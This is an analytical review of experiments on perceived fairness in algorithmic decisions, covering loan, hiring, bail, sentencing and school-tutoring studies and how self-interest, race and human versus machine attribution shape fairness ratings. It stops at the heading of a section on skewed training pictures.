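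People who agree on the cause of a gap can still draw different conclusions from it. If an algorithm learned from employers who discriminated in the past, some people may distrust it, while others may still prefer it to the employers. A shortage of data about one race can explain why a model does worse for that race, but people may object to the shortage itself. Knowing the cause also doesn't settle who is responsible for the gap or whether anyone could have avoided it.

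None of the four studies tested the most contested explanation. A researcher could do so with the false positive rates from the bail experiment by Harrison and colleagues, 45% for one race and 24% for the other. Some participants would read that the court applied one threshold to everyone and that the groups' recorded rates of missed trials differ. Others would read that the court used a stricter threshold for one group, or that the records are unreliable because of how the authorities kept them. Everyone would see the same chart. The researcher would also need to ask participants what they thought had caused the gap, since some would not believe the explanation they had read.

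## Experiments on people who are themselves judged

Most participants in the experiments so far judged decisions about other people. Someone an algorithm has just turned down has a personal stake, and psychologists have long found that people think a procedure is fairer when it goes their way. *Outcome favourability* is whether a decision went the person's way, regardless of whether they deserved it. For example, a student can be delighted with a grade and know that it is too high. People may also show *own-group favouritism*, judging a system more kindly when it favours people like themselves. If these effects are strong, fairness ratings could mostly reflect whether the system favoured the person giving the rating or their group.

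### Passing or failing

Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested this on 579 Mechanical Turk workers, using "Masters" status, a qualification that workers value and that gives access to exclusive tasks that often pay more. Participants read that the platform was trying out a new algorithm for awarding it. They saw a short account of how the algorithm worked and a table of its error rates, answered quiz questions on what they had read, and said whether they expected to pass. Then they entered their worker ID, supposedly so that the algorithm could look up their record, and were told that they had passed or failed. The result was random, as the researchers explained at the end.

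Some participants saw error rates that were nearly equal across groups, and others saw uneven rates taken from an earlier study of computer vision software.

| Group | Uneven version | Level version |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Women | 10.7% | 6.3% |
| Under 25 | 1.2% | 6.5% |
| 25 to 45 | 3.6% | 6.2% |
| Over 45 | 9.8% | 6.4% |
| White | 0.7% | 6.5% |
| Asian | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Hispanic | 5.8% | 6.4% |
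| Native American | 6.7% | 6.5% |
| Other | 14.1% | 6.2% |

Participants then rated six statements about the process from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the answers. Failing lowered this average by 1.03 points, while uneven error rates lowered it by 0.40. People who had expected to fail also gave ratings 0.66 points lower than people who had expected to pass. Together, these estimates imply the following averages:

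| Expected and actual result | Level errors | Uneven errors |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to pass, passed | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Expected to pass, failed | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| Expected to fail, passed | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Expected to fail, failed | 3.2 | 2.8 |

People who failed rated even the system with level errors below the scale's midpoint of 4, with averages of 3.2 and 3.9. People with the same expectations whom the uneven system had passed rated that system higher. Wang and colleagues do not report what share of rejected people thought the level system unfair, but individual ratings varied widely (the standard deviation across the whole sample was 1.5 points), so these averages must include many low scores. A developer could therefore equalise error rates almost perfectly and still have many rejected people call the system unfair.

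Some of those low scores may reflect doubts about the algorithm's competence. The six statements covered fairness to job-seekers, but also whether the process would make mistakes and whether it would lead to great hiring decisions. Answers to all six were closely correlated, which suggests that participants answered them all based on a general opinion of the algorithm.

The comparison between 1.03 and 0.40 also depends on the size of the differences the researchers chose to test. Passing or failing is the largest difference in outcome this test allows, but the gaps in error rates could have been much wider. The table also did not separate the two kinds of error, so a woman who read that the algorithm was wrong about 10.7% of women could not tell whether it wrongly failed them or wrongly passed them. The experiment therefore compared a definite personal loss with a vague harm to a group. Wang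 and colleagues acknowledge both limits and suggest that later experiments separate false positives from false negatives.

#### Is it only self-interest?

People who had expected to fail rated the algorithm as less fair when they failed than when they passed (p = 0.02). For a worker with a strong record, failing is some evidence that the algorithm makes mistakes, which is a better reason than self-interest to rate it as less fair. But this does not seem to be the whole explanation, because it would not lower the ratings of people who had expected to fail.

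This does not quite settle the matter, because some people may have expected to fail for reasons unrelated to their work. One participant said that being a woman over 54 put her at two disadvantages with this system. For someone like her, failing confirms a suspicion of bias. Her answer also points to a small weakness in the analysis, because participants stated their expectations after seeing the error rates. Holding expectations constant may therefore have removed part of the effect of the uneven table.

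This experiment found little sign of own-group favouritism. The uneven table showed an error rate four times as high for women as for men, yet men and women lowered their ratings by similar amounts. The researchers also checked for differences by age, race, education and computer literacy. The only significant difference was that Hispanic participants minded uneven errors less than others did, but the analysis included 22 such checks, enough to produce about one false positive by chance.

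The published table has no row for Black workers in either version, although the analysis includes Black participants as a group. A Black participant would presumably have looked under "Other", which has the highest error rate in the uneven version and the lowest in the level version. Participants may have seen more than the published summary shows. If they did not, the experiment cannot show how people react when they are shown that errors fall on Black workers, the case most of the public argument has been about.

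#### Who built it, and how openly

The descriptions participants read also varied in who had built the algorithm (an outside company, the platform's own computer scientists, or those scientists together with other staff) and whether the platform published details of it. Neither changed the average rating, but both changed how much uneven errors lowered it. In the published estimates, averaged over the other features, uneven errors lowered ratings by about a point when an outside company had built the algorithm and hardly at all when the platform had built it. They lowered ratings by about 0.6 points when the platform published details and by about 0.1 when it did not.

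The finding about outsourcing is stronger than the one about openness. Wang and colleagues tested ten combinations of this kind, and after correction for that many tests, the results for outsourcing (p < 0.001) would remain significant but the result for openness (p < 0.05) would not. The researchers suggest that people trust an internal team to have good reasons for uneven errors, such as better overall accuracy. That may be part of the explanation, but when errors were even across groups, participants rated the outside company's algorithm about 0.4 points *higher* than the internal ones, which a general distrust of outsiders does not explain. Perhaps people hold a specialist company to a higher standard and give it credit when it meets that standard. The researchers suspect that openness matters because people expect more fairness from an organisation that publishes its benchmarks, and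 uneven errors then disappoint them.

### Applying for a loan again and again

Workers in that experiment got one decision and could do nothing about it. Gemalmaz and Yin (2022), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Fairness Perceptions and Retention in Repeated Interactions*, let people come back or walk away. In the first of two experiments, 809 Mechanical Turk workers played small business owners who could apply to a bank for a loan up to ten times. Each player had a random credit score and belonged at random to a "red" or a "blue" group. An AI system approved applications with these probabilities:

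| Credit score | Level system, both groups | Uneven system, red | Uneven system, blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (660 or more) | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| Low (below 660) | 30% | 40% | 20% |

After each application, players learned their own result and saw flowcharts of the system's decisions on at least a thousand simulated applicants from both groups. They had to apply once and could then stop at any time. At the end they rated six statements about the system's fairness, for a total score between 6 and 30.

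| Difference from the level system | Fairness rating | Number of applications |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven system, all players | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Uneven system, own group favoured | +0.57 | +0.58 |
| Uneven system, own group disfavoured | −0.68 | −0.69 |

Only the two figures for the disfavoured group are statistically significant. Gemalmaz and Yin conclude that ratings depended on whether the system favoured the player's own group, and that unequal treatment as such made no difference. However, the first row is close to zero because the ratings of the favoured and disfavoured groups moved in opposite directions and nearly cancelled out. The effects were also small. A drop of 0.68 on a scale with a range of 24 points equals about 0.17 on a seven-point scale, less than half the drop that uneven errors caused in the experiment by Wang and colleagues. Gemalmaz and Yin point out that arbitrary colours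 may matter less to people than race or sex.

Self-interest does not explain the ratings well even here. Both high and low scorers in the red group gained from the uneven system, but mainly the low scorers rated it as fairer. The lowest scorers in that group rated it an estimated two points higher, or slightly less, than their counterparts rated the level system, while the highest scorers rated it slightly lower than theirs did. Players who said fairness was very important to them gave lower ratings overall, but did not react more strongly to the uneven system than other players did.

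#### Fairness ratings and staying are different things

Players in this game could have stopped applying for financial reasons alone, so the number of applications is not a reliable sign of resentment that they would not report in a survey. An application cost 50 coins and returned 100 if the bank approved it, and players kept their coins as a cash bonus. Applying therefore paid off on average only for someone with a better than even chance of approval. A high scorer in the blue group could expect to gain 20 coins per application from the level system and nothing from the uneven one, which was a good reason to stop applying even without any resentment.

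The second experiment, with 636 new players, separated these motives. Everyone was in the red group and faced the same chances of approval, 70% or 30%, while the blue group's chances were the same, lower or higher. Players kept applying at almost the same rate in all three versions. They seem to have decided whether to stay based on their own prospects, not on how the bank treated the other group.

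The fairness ratings, in contrast, did depend on the other group. Players rated the system that favoured the *blue* group as the fairest of the three, significantly above the one that treated both groups alike, which is the opposite of what own-group favouritism predicts. Some players explained that the system was fair because most applicants with good credit got their loans. A bank that is more generous to the blue group approves more people in total (57.5% in this version, compared with 50% under equal treatment), and players may have taken the higher approval rate as a sign of fairness.

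Gemalmaz and Yin tested this idea by pooling both experiments. Fairness ratings were about one point higher when the overall approval rate was ten percentage points higher. At the same overall approval rate, players also gave higher ratings when their own group had the advantage. A player's own chance of approval clearly predicted the number of applications but not the fairness rating. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and it cannot show whether players cared about approvals in general or only about approvals for particular kinds of applicant, because these rose and fell together. Still, a lender might raise its fairness ratings by approving more loans for everyone, including people who will default.

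#### When people can improve their chances

A follow-up study, *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (Gemalmaz and Yin, 2024), let players pay five coins for a chance to raise their credit score before applying. Real applicants can often do something similar, and an unfair system might either discourage them from trying or motivate them to try harder. In the first of three experiments, with 368 people, players in the group disfavoured by the uneven system tried to improve their score about as often as those under the level system, and applied about as often. But they rated the system as less fair, by 1.4 points on the same 6-to-30 scale.

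The researchers then varied whether improving was hardest or easiest for people with low scores. In the first version, belonging to the disfavoured group lowered fairness ratings by 2.1 points. In the second, the drop was 0.6 points, which was not significant. Gemalmaz and Yin conclude that bias seems especially unfair when the people who most need to improve find it hardest. Judging by the published intervals, though, the difference between the two drops is not quite significant (a z-score of about 1.7). In the first version, players as a whole also rated the system that treated the groups equally 1.5 points fairer than the unequal one, so unequal treatment can lower the average rating as well as the ratings of those it hurts.

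A third experiment, with 416 people, replaced the coloured groups with the players' own gender. Bias still had no effect on how often people applied or tried to improve. This suggests the earlier result was not just due to the groups being meaningless. However, none of these players stood to lose more than a few dollars.

### When the loser is a friend of another race

Kim and colleagues used people's real racial identities. They asked 604 participants, 442 of them White and 162 people of colour, to think of a friend of a different race who was like them in gender, age, education and economic status. Participants then read nine short scenarios in which they and the friend used the same automated service and one of them did worse. For example, a bank's website offered one of them a higher interest rate, or a voice assistant misheard one of them more often. Half of the participants did worse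 than the friend in every scenario, and the other half did better in every scenario.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | People of colour, friend loses | People of colour, self loses | White, friend loses | White, self loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the outcome | 3.31 | 2.83 | 3.09 | 3.14 |
| Trust in the system | 2.89 | 2.49 | 2.57 | 2.84 |
| Outcome is questionable | 4.89 | 5.36 | 5.37 | 4.69 |
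| Likely in everyday life | 3.96 | 4.07 | 4.32 | 3.50 |

People of colour rated the outcome as less fair when they were the ones who lost. White participants' fairness ratings differed by only 0.05 points, which could easily be chance. A direct test showed a significant difference between the two groups' reactions (p = 0.008), but White participants did not reliably judge bias against themselves to be fairer. Kim and colleagues describe the pattern among White participants as the opposite of that among people of colour, which is true of trust and of the tendency to question the outcome, but not reliably of fairness.

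Even so, self-interest is a poor explanation, because it should make everyone rate their own losses as less fair. Participants even had to rate how fair the outcome was "for you", wording that encouraged a selfish answer. The two groups may have understood the same event differently, since the scenarios never stated that race had caused the difference. White participants thought their own loss was much less likely to happen in everyday life than a friend's, so they may have blamed a glitch or something ordinary about their finances. When the friend of colour lost, discrimination was a familiar explanation.

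People of colour may have recognised their own losses as discrimination for the same reason. Those who had chosen a White friend found their own loss more likely than the friend's, and those who had chosen another person of colour found their own loss less likely. The last row of the table combines these two groups, and there people of colour thought both outcomes about equally likely. Of these participants, 42% had chosen a friend who was not White.

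White participants may also have been reluctant to approve of a system that had disadvantaged a friend of colour, either out of real concern or to give an acceptable answer. An experiment could separate this reluctance from doubt that race was involved by telling some participants that the system had used race and others that it had not. If doubt alone explained the earlier result, White participants' ratings of their own losses should fall once they learn that the system used race.

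The scenarios describe one person doing worse than one friend and give no figures for groups, so they cannot show how people would judge a gap in error rates.

### Imagined verdicts and real conversations

Later work confirms that outcomes strongly affect perceived fairness. Choi and Chao (2024), in *For Me or Against Me?*, asked people to imagine a dispute with a colleague over credit for a project, settled by either an AI system or a human manager. Participants rated how fair, unbiased and impartial the decision-maker was on seven-point scales. They rated the AI system lower when it decided against them than when it decided for them, by about 0.9 points in an experiment with 177 students in Asia and about 1.5 points in one with 421 Americans. The drop was larger for the human manager. The AI system was the same whether participants won or lost, and they had no information about its errors,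 yet losing made it seem less impartial as well as less fair.

In another of their experiments, all participants imagined losing a bonus, but some first read that AI can learn to copy biased human decisions. This warning lowered ratings of the AI system by only about 0.13 points, according to the published estimates. A general statement that bias is possible may have little effect on people who are already reacting to a personal loss.

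The algorithm was invisible in all of these experiments. *Skin-Deep Bias* (Lau, Stark and colleagues, 2026) instead presented it as a photorealistic avatar in a simulated job interview. The researchers recruited 228 people in Britain, Germany and the United States and analysed the results of 215, all of them Black or White men or women. The avatar asked each person four questions about a customer support job and responded to the answers in real time. It then told every applicant, in a pre-recorded video, that they had not got the job. The researchers varied only whether the avatar shared the applicant's race, sex, both or neither.

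| Avatar shares the applicant's | Fairness of the outcome (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Race and sex | 2.92 |
| Sex only | 2.64 |
| Race only | 2.62 |
| Neither | 2.90 |

The top and bottom rows are almost equal, and the partial matches are lower. If people simply preferred interviewers like themselves, the top row should be the highest and the bottom row the lowest. Lau and colleagues suggest that mixed signals of identity lead to closer scrutiny. They offered this explanation after the fact, for a result nobody had a strong reason to expect, and the evidence for the result is thin. The overall pattern is significant (p = 0.03), but with about 54 people in each group, no single gap of 0.3 points is. The researchers also ran around two dozen tests of the effects of matching on ratings, speech and eye movements, and four were significant.

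Applicants were also somewhat more inclined to think that their ethnicity had affected their treatment when the avatar was of another race (2.19 compared with 1.82 out of 5). Both averages are low, so most people did not suspect bias even then. This comparison combines Black applicants who met a White avatar with White applicants who met a Black one. The two groups may have reacted differently, as White participants and people of colour did in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, so separate results would be useful.

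Because the avatar rejected every applicant, the experiment cannot measure outcome favourability. It does show that a system's appearance can affect suspicions of bias when the decision never varies. Some applicants also complained that the avatar had praised their answers before rejecting them.

### Does self-interest spoil the measure?

Whether fairness ratings can be taken at face value depends on what they are used for. A company that wants to know how many rejected applicants will feel badly treated can take their answers at face value, because resentment at losing is part of what it needs to predict. But an average rating can mislead someone who treats it as evidence about the system itself. Suppose two algorithms differ in how evenly their errors fall across groups and in what share of applicants they pass. By Wang and colleagues' estimates, the algorithm with uneven errors would get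 the same average rating as the other if its pass rate were about 38 percentage points higher (0.396 divided by 1.034). Anyone comparing the two averages would conclude that participants saw no difference in fairness.

That problem affects comparisons between systems with different pass rates. When researchers assign outcomes at random, as Wang and colleagues did, winners and losers are equally common under each system, and uneven errors still affect the ratings. So self-interest strongly influences the ratings, but it is not the only influence. It also fails to predict several results, including the ratings by well-qualified borrowers in the favoured group and White participants' ratings of their own losses.

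Adjusting statistically for outcomes can also be a mistake. If a real system wrongly denies one group more often, more people in that group who deserved a loan or a job will fail to get one, and they will rate the system as less fair as a result. An analyst who adjusted for outcomes before comparing the groups would leave out part of that harm. It matters whether the rejected person should have been accepted, but none of these experiments told participants that. Their outcomes were random or imaginary, so nobody could tell a wrongful denial from a correct one.

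Observers with nothing at stake avoid this difficulty, but they may not understand how it feels to be disadvantaged. Among people with a stake, the choice of whom to survey can also bias the results. In the first loan experiment, members of the disfavoured group gave lower ratings and stopped applying sooner, so a bank that surveyed only its current applicants would hear less from the people with the most reason to complain.

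## Experiments that credit the same errors to a person or a machine

In the bail experiment by Harrison and colleagues, many participants preferred a human judge to a model, but they saw error rates only for the model. They may have expected a judge to make fewer mistakes, or they may have objected to a machine deciding at all. Researchers can separate these possibilities by showing everyone the same predictions and crediting them to a person in one version and to a machine in the other.

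### The same ten loan predictions

*People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) reports such an experiment with 179 American Mechanical Turk workers. Each participant saw predictions about ten loan applicants, described as coming from either a "credit analyst" or a "statistical model". For each applicant, participants read a short profile and the predicted chance of repayment, guessed whether the prediction was right, learned whether the applicant had repaid, and then rated the prediction on five-point scales. They could earn a bonus for good guesses, which gave them a reason to pay attention.

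Eight of the ten applicants, four men and four women, had repaid. Every participant saw four of these eight get a very low predicted chance of repayment, which amounts to a wrongful denial. Only the split of these four errors between men and women varied.

| | Even errors | Biased errors |
|---|---|---|
| Men who repaid, wrongly predicted to default | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Women who repaid, wrongly predicted to default | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
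| Correct predictions | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The groups are men and women, not races, so the results may not carry over to errors that fall on Black applicants. The biased version is also extreme, because it rejects every woman who would have repaid and no man who would have. Men and women repaid equally often, so nobody could excuse the gap by citing different repayment rates.

Participants rated the model lower than the analyst on all four questions. The table gives these differences, measured in standard deviations, for participants' overall ratings at the end and for the average of their earlier ratings.

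| Rating | Model's deficit at the end | Model's deficit along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Fair | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Understandable | 0.41 | 0.31 (not significant) |
| Suitable for real use | 0.53 | 0.34 |

A deficit of 0.33 is modest. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the model would give a lower fairness rating than a random person who saw the analyst about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. With so few participants, the true deficit could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.6. Participants also rated the model as less accurate, although it was right exactly as often as the analyst and they saw the result of every prediction. Part of the lower fairness rating may therefore come from a mistaken impression that the model did worse.

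Before participants saw a mistake, they rated the model and the analyst about equally, with differences of at most 0.13 standard deviations. After the first mistake, ratings of both fell, but the model's fell further, leaving it 0.34 standard deviations below the analyst on fairness. This suggests that people judged the model's mistakes more harshly, rather than starting with a strong objection to a model predicting repayment. The early ratings are noisy, though, because the four mistakes were placed at random among ten applicants, and participants saw an average of only 1.2 correct predictions before the first mistake.

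#### Do biased errors widen the gap?

Mok and colleagues also conclude that people judge a machine more harshly than a person for biased errors. When the errors were biased, the first mistake lowered the model's fairness rating by 0.43 standard deviations more than the analyst's. The corresponding differences on the four questions ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 when errors fell evenly across groups, and none was significant.

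The researchers don't report testing whether the gap was larger under biased errors than under even ones, so this is again an inference from one significant and one non-significant result. For fairness, the difference between the two gaps is between 0.08 and 0.32, based on the published figures. With around 45 people in each of the four groups, its standard error is about 0.3, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence is somewhat better for how understandable the predictions seemed, where the model's extra drop under biased errors was 0.85.

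The larger drop in the biased version probably did not come from a considered judgement that the model was biased. Mok and colleagues measured the shift after a single mistake, when most participants had seen only two or three applicants. Participants in the biased version had seen one woman wrongly turned down, and could hardly have known that the next three mistakes would also concern women.

By chance, 57% of the people who saw the model were women, compared with 35% of those who saw the analyst. Men and women gave similar ratings on average, but women may still have reacted more strongly when the errors fell on women, which would have lowered the model's ratings in the biased version. In Bansak and Paulson's much larger experiment, which did use race, error rates had about the same relative importance whether the decision-maker was a person or an algorithm.

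At the end of the experiment, participants rated the model with even errors about as highly as the analyst with biased ones, with differences ranging from −0.17 to 0.15 standard deviations. Being a machine may therefore lower a predictor's ratings about as much as making all its mistakes about women does, but the groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a real difference of 0.3 or 0.4, which is as large as the model's whole deficit in fairness ratings. The equivalence is also harder to believe because, after the first mistake, people rated the biased analyst slightly higher than the analyst with even errors, by between 0.13 and 0.34 standard deviations. This difference was only borderline significant, but it gives no sign that bias lowered the analyst's ratings at that stage. Mok and colleagues speculate that people expect humans to be biased and hold machines to a higher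 standard.

The written comments followed the same pattern as the ratings. Of the comments that the researchers could classify, 8 of 34 about the model mentioned unfairness, compared with 4 of 44 about the analyst. The difference in praise was clearer, since 2 of 34 comments praised the model and 11 of 44 praised the analyst. Two people who had watched the analyst turn down every creditworthy woman called the analyst fair.

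### A judge who reviews the machine's advice

In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) studied the tendency to see a machine's ruling as less fair than a human judge's, which they call the human-AI fairness gap. Across two experiments, 7,651 people evaluated decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. The decision-maker was a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but kept the final say.

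Adding the human reviewer eliminated the gap, even when the review was brief. The researchers described the judge's review as either thorough or brief, both for judges who worked alone and for judges with algorithmic help, according to a seminar notice about an earlier version of the study, NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*.

The effect was complete among White participants and among conservatives, but only partial among Black liberals. In the earlier version, Black participants also saw a significantly smaller gap between robot and human courts than White participants did. Some Black participants may have had less confidence in human judges to begin with, which would explain both findings because a judge's signature would then add less. They may also have distrusted the algorithms more. *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi and Giannetti, 2026) cites a Pew survey in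 which 61% of Black respondents and 49% of White respondents considered criminal justice algorithms unfair.

Chen and colleagues worry that courts could exploit the main result, a danger they call "human-washing". If a bail tool wrongly flags 150 innocent people in one group and 90 in another, and a judge approves each recommendation after only a glance, the court will jail the same 150 and 90 people. Yet the public may consider the process as fair as an ordinary hearing. Officials could then make a skewed system acceptable more easily by adding a judge's signature than by reducing the system's errors.

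How serious this is depends on whether reviewers catch mistakes, and they may not catch enough. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, a paper summarised by the Social Science Research Council, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked education experts to review student work that came with a deliberately wrong score. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22% further from the right one if the score was labelled as AI-generated. A harsh mark resembles a wrongful denial, the kind of error that reviewers most need to correct.

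Participants' insensitivity to the depth of review has more than one possible explanation. They may have assumed that even a quick look would catch the worst mistakes. Or they may have cared less about catching mistakes than about having a person answerable for the result, in which case a brief review would satisfy them even if they knew it changed nothing. Telling participants how often the judge had overruled the algorithm would help distinguish these explanations. If people only want mistakes corrected, a judge who has never overruled the algorithm should not increase perceived fairness.

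### Black, Hispanic and White views of judges who use AI

Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) recruited 1,800 Americans for *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, with equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and White participants. Half read about a bail decision and half about a sentencing decision. The judge relied on expertise alone, used both expertise and an AI tool, or relied fully on the tool. Participants then answered four questions about procedural fairness on a scale from 1 to 5.

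The judge who used expertise alone averaged 3.44, the judge who relied on AI averaged 3.21, and the judge who combined the two averaged 3.35. All the differences were significant. Keeping a human involved therefore closed about 60% of the gap, whereas Chen and colleagues found that it closed the whole gap.

These differences look small partly because only one of the four questions asked about the judge in the story. The others asked about judges in general, and one short story is unlikely to change anyone's opinion of the whole profession. Participants also chose words to describe what they had read, and the researchers added a point for each positive word and subtracted one for each negative word. The judge who relied on expertise scored 7.2, the one who combined expertise and AI scored 5.6, and the one who relied on AI scored 1.4. That gap is more than twice as large, relative to the spread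 of answers, as the gap in procedural fairness.

The results by race are less tidy than the paper's summary of them.

| Average procedural fairness (1 to 5) | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail: expertise alone | 3.48 | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Bail: expertise and AI | 3.36 | 3.33 | 3.38 |
| Bail: AI alone | 3.09 | 3.21 | 3.15 |
| Sentencing: expertise alone | 3.59 | 3.44 | 3.41 |
| Sentencing: expertise and AI | 3.32 | 3.37 | 3.37 |
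| Sentencing: AI alone | 3.49 | 3.09 | 3.21 |

Fine and colleagues write that Black participants saw AI-augmented decisions as fairer than White and Hispanic participants did. But when a judge combined expertise with AI, Black participants' ratings were about the same as everyone else's for bail and slightly lower for sentencing. Averaged over all the versions, Black participants did give higher ratings (3.39, compared with 3.32 for White and 3.30 for Hispanic participants). However, they also gave the highest ratings to judges who used no AI, so the higher average is not evidence that they viewed AI more favourably.

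The effect of using AI did not differ significantly by race, either for procedural fairness (p = 0.087) or for the choice of words (p = 0.40). For procedural fairness, however, there was a significant three-way interaction between AI use, race and type of decision. Relying on AI instead of expertise lowered Black participants' ratings by 0.39 points for bail but only 0.10 for sentencing. Hispanic participants' ratings fell less for bail (0.15) than for sentencing (0.35), and White participants' ratings fell by about 0.2 for both.

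Fine and colleagues suggest that Black participants may welcome AI in sentencing because it limits a judge's discretion. This would explain why they rated the judge who relied on AI fairly well, but not why they rated the judge who combined AI with expertise even lower, or why they reacted differently to bail, where judges also have discretion. Each cell in the table represents only about 100 people, so until someone repeats the result, the safest reading is that all three groups preferred a judge who used expertise, and that the study did not establish a consistent racial difference in how much AI bothered them.

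Participants who believed that judges trust AI also trusted it more themselves, and this relationship was stronger among Black participants. For each additional point of trust they attributed to judges, their own trust was 0.65 points higher, compared with 0.38 among White participants. The researchers took this as evidence that endorsement by judges can build public trust. But they did not vary how much the judge in the story trusted the tool, so people who already liked AI may have assumed that judges like it too.

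The stories contained no errors. This helps isolate the effect of AI involvement, but participants could imagine that the tool was much less accurate than the judge.

### When parents prefer the algorithm

By contrast, *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness* (Johnson and Zhang, 2025) found that most American parents thought an algorithm fairer than the alternatives. The nationally representative survey, from November 2021, included 4,378 people whose children were in school or had been. They read about a school district that could not afford a tutor for every pupil who needed one and was considering an algorithm that predicted which pupils would have to repeat ninth grade. The researchers randomly chose which existing method the algorithm would replace, and asked which of the two was fairer.

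| Existing method | Parents who thought the algorithm fairer |
|---|---|
| School counsellor's judgement | 54% |
| Requests from parents | 56% |
| Simple rule based on income and test scores | 61% |
| Lottery weighted by need | 81% |

Across all four versions, 63% chose the algorithm, but the comparison with a lottery raised that figure considerably. Parents only narrowly favoured the algorithm over a counsellor, the closest equivalent of the loan analyst or the judge. They disliked the lottery because it might give a tutor to someone who did not need one, and many thought the algorithm better than a simple rule because it used more information.

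Parents' views of the two methods that relied on people also varied sharply. Among parents with a college degree, 70% thought the algorithm was fairer than parents' requests, compared with 40% of those who had not gone beyond high school. Among liberals, 62% thought so, compared with 32% of conservatives. Johnson and Zhang had expected views to differ by race, but found few consistent differences.

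#### After the news of bias

All the parents then read an update saying that the district had noticed an error a year after adopting the algorithm. The algorithm wrongly rated pupils who had often moved house as having little need, because it lacked their records from previous schools. Many of these pupils came from poorer families, and the algorithm never recommended any of them for a tutor. The wrongful denial was as complete as in the biased loan predictions, but here the parents also learned its cause.

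After learning of the bias, 43% of parents still said the district should use the algorithm. Among those who had called it fairer, 37% now recommended against it, so the news mattered, but most still supported it.

The fall from 63% to 43% does not isolate the effect of the news, because the question also changed. Parents first said which method was fairer and then which one the district should use, and no group answered the second question without reading the update. Some parents might have considered the algorithm fairer but recommended another method because of the algorithm's cost, for example. Asking parents for an opinion immediately after telling them about a fault also hints at the expected answer.

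Comparisons between groups of parents avoid some of these problems, since everyone read the same text. Among parents who had first favoured the algorithm, those with no more than a high school education were 10 percentage points more likely to turn against it than those with a college degree. Those with incomes under $30,000 were 8 points more likely to turn against it than those with incomes over $100,000. Political ideology made no significant difference, and neither Black nor Hispanic parents differed significantly from White parents. Johnson and Zhang infer that people closest to the harm object most, and warn that better-off parents may go on supporting a system whose errors fall on others. The results on income and education fit that inference, but the researchers did not ask whether the parents had themselves moved house often.

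The update described only the algorithm's errors. A busy counsellor might also overlook pupils who had recently arrived, and a system based on parents' requests would miss any whose parents did not know how to ask. More parents might have kept the algorithm if they had read about those failures too. An experiment could attribute the same oversight to a counsellor in one version and to the algorithm in another, to test whether parents object to the missed pupils or to a machine missing them.

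### What might reconcile the results

Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the algorithm is compared with. The parents' support for the same algorithm ranged from 54% to 81% depending on what it would replace. People may consider an algorithm fairer than a lottery but less fair than a judge, so asking whether they find algorithms fair in general is unlikely to produce a stable answer.

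Beliefs about accuracy probably also explain part of the difference. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, an earlier study, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia concluded that people favoured human judges more because they expected accurate results and thorough consideration than because they thought a human would listen better. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach studied policing, school admissions and refugee placement in *Fair governance with humans and machines*, and also found that beliefs about accuracy partly explained the differences in perceived fairness. Many of the parents who chose the algorithm also did so because they thought it would find the right pupils. If people expect a machine to identify need well but judge a defendant badly, they can apply the same standard of fairness to both uses and still consider one fair and the other unfair.

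Accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, because participants in the loan experiment saw identical results and still preferred the analyst. People also disagree about whether a decision-maker ought to know the person being judged. Among parents who commented on the algorithm's impersonality, nearly all who chose the algorithm counted this in its favour, for example because a counsellor might have favourites. Nearly all who chose a counsellor or parents' requests counted it against the algorithm, because data cannot show what is happening in a child's home. Bonezzi and Ostinelli (2021) found that people expect algorithms to apply rules regardless of who is being judged, and therefore think them less likely than humans to produce biased decisions. This belief should increase support for algorithms most where people fear favouritism or prejudice. Bigman, Yam and colleagues, in *Threat of racial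 and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making*, found such a shift towards algorithms in medicine.

The same belief could affect how people react when a machine does discriminate, but the evidence on this conflicts. In eight studies reported in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination*, Bigman, Wilson and colleagues found that people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did. The researchers attribute this to the belief that a machine has no prejudiced motives. Their finding is compatible with the lower fairness ratings in the loan experiment. Anger depends heavily on motive, so a person can think a model's decisions are less fair than an analyst's and still see nobody to be angry with.

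*People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) is harder to reconcile with the other findings. In its four studies with 1,252 people, participants thought an algorithm was *more* motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing. The difference between fairness and outrage cannot explain this, since both teams, which shared one researcher, studied beliefs about motive.

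People's reactions to discrimination may depend on how it came about. Sarial-Abi and Giannetti studied racial minorities, women and older adults whose own group an algorithm had disadvantaged. These participants reacted worse to the company when the algorithm seemed to sort people into social categories as a human would, for instance by using a stand-in such as a postcode. An algorithm that people expected to ignore group membership may lose that advantage when it appears to take it into account. The four wrongly refused women could have given this impression, and the missing school records probably did so less, because they offered a technical reason for the mistakes. Nobody has tested that comparison directly. A test would need to present the same errors with each explanation, and credit them to a human in some versions and a machine in others.

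## Experiments in which people must notice the bias themselves

Parents could turn against the school-tutoring algorithm because someone had found its fault and told them about it. Most experiments on perceived fairness similarly show participants the error rates, and people who see a gap in these rates often object to it. Recruiters, borrowers and defendants rarely get such figures, so they have to spot any pattern themselves from the one or more decisions they see.

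### Skewed training pictures

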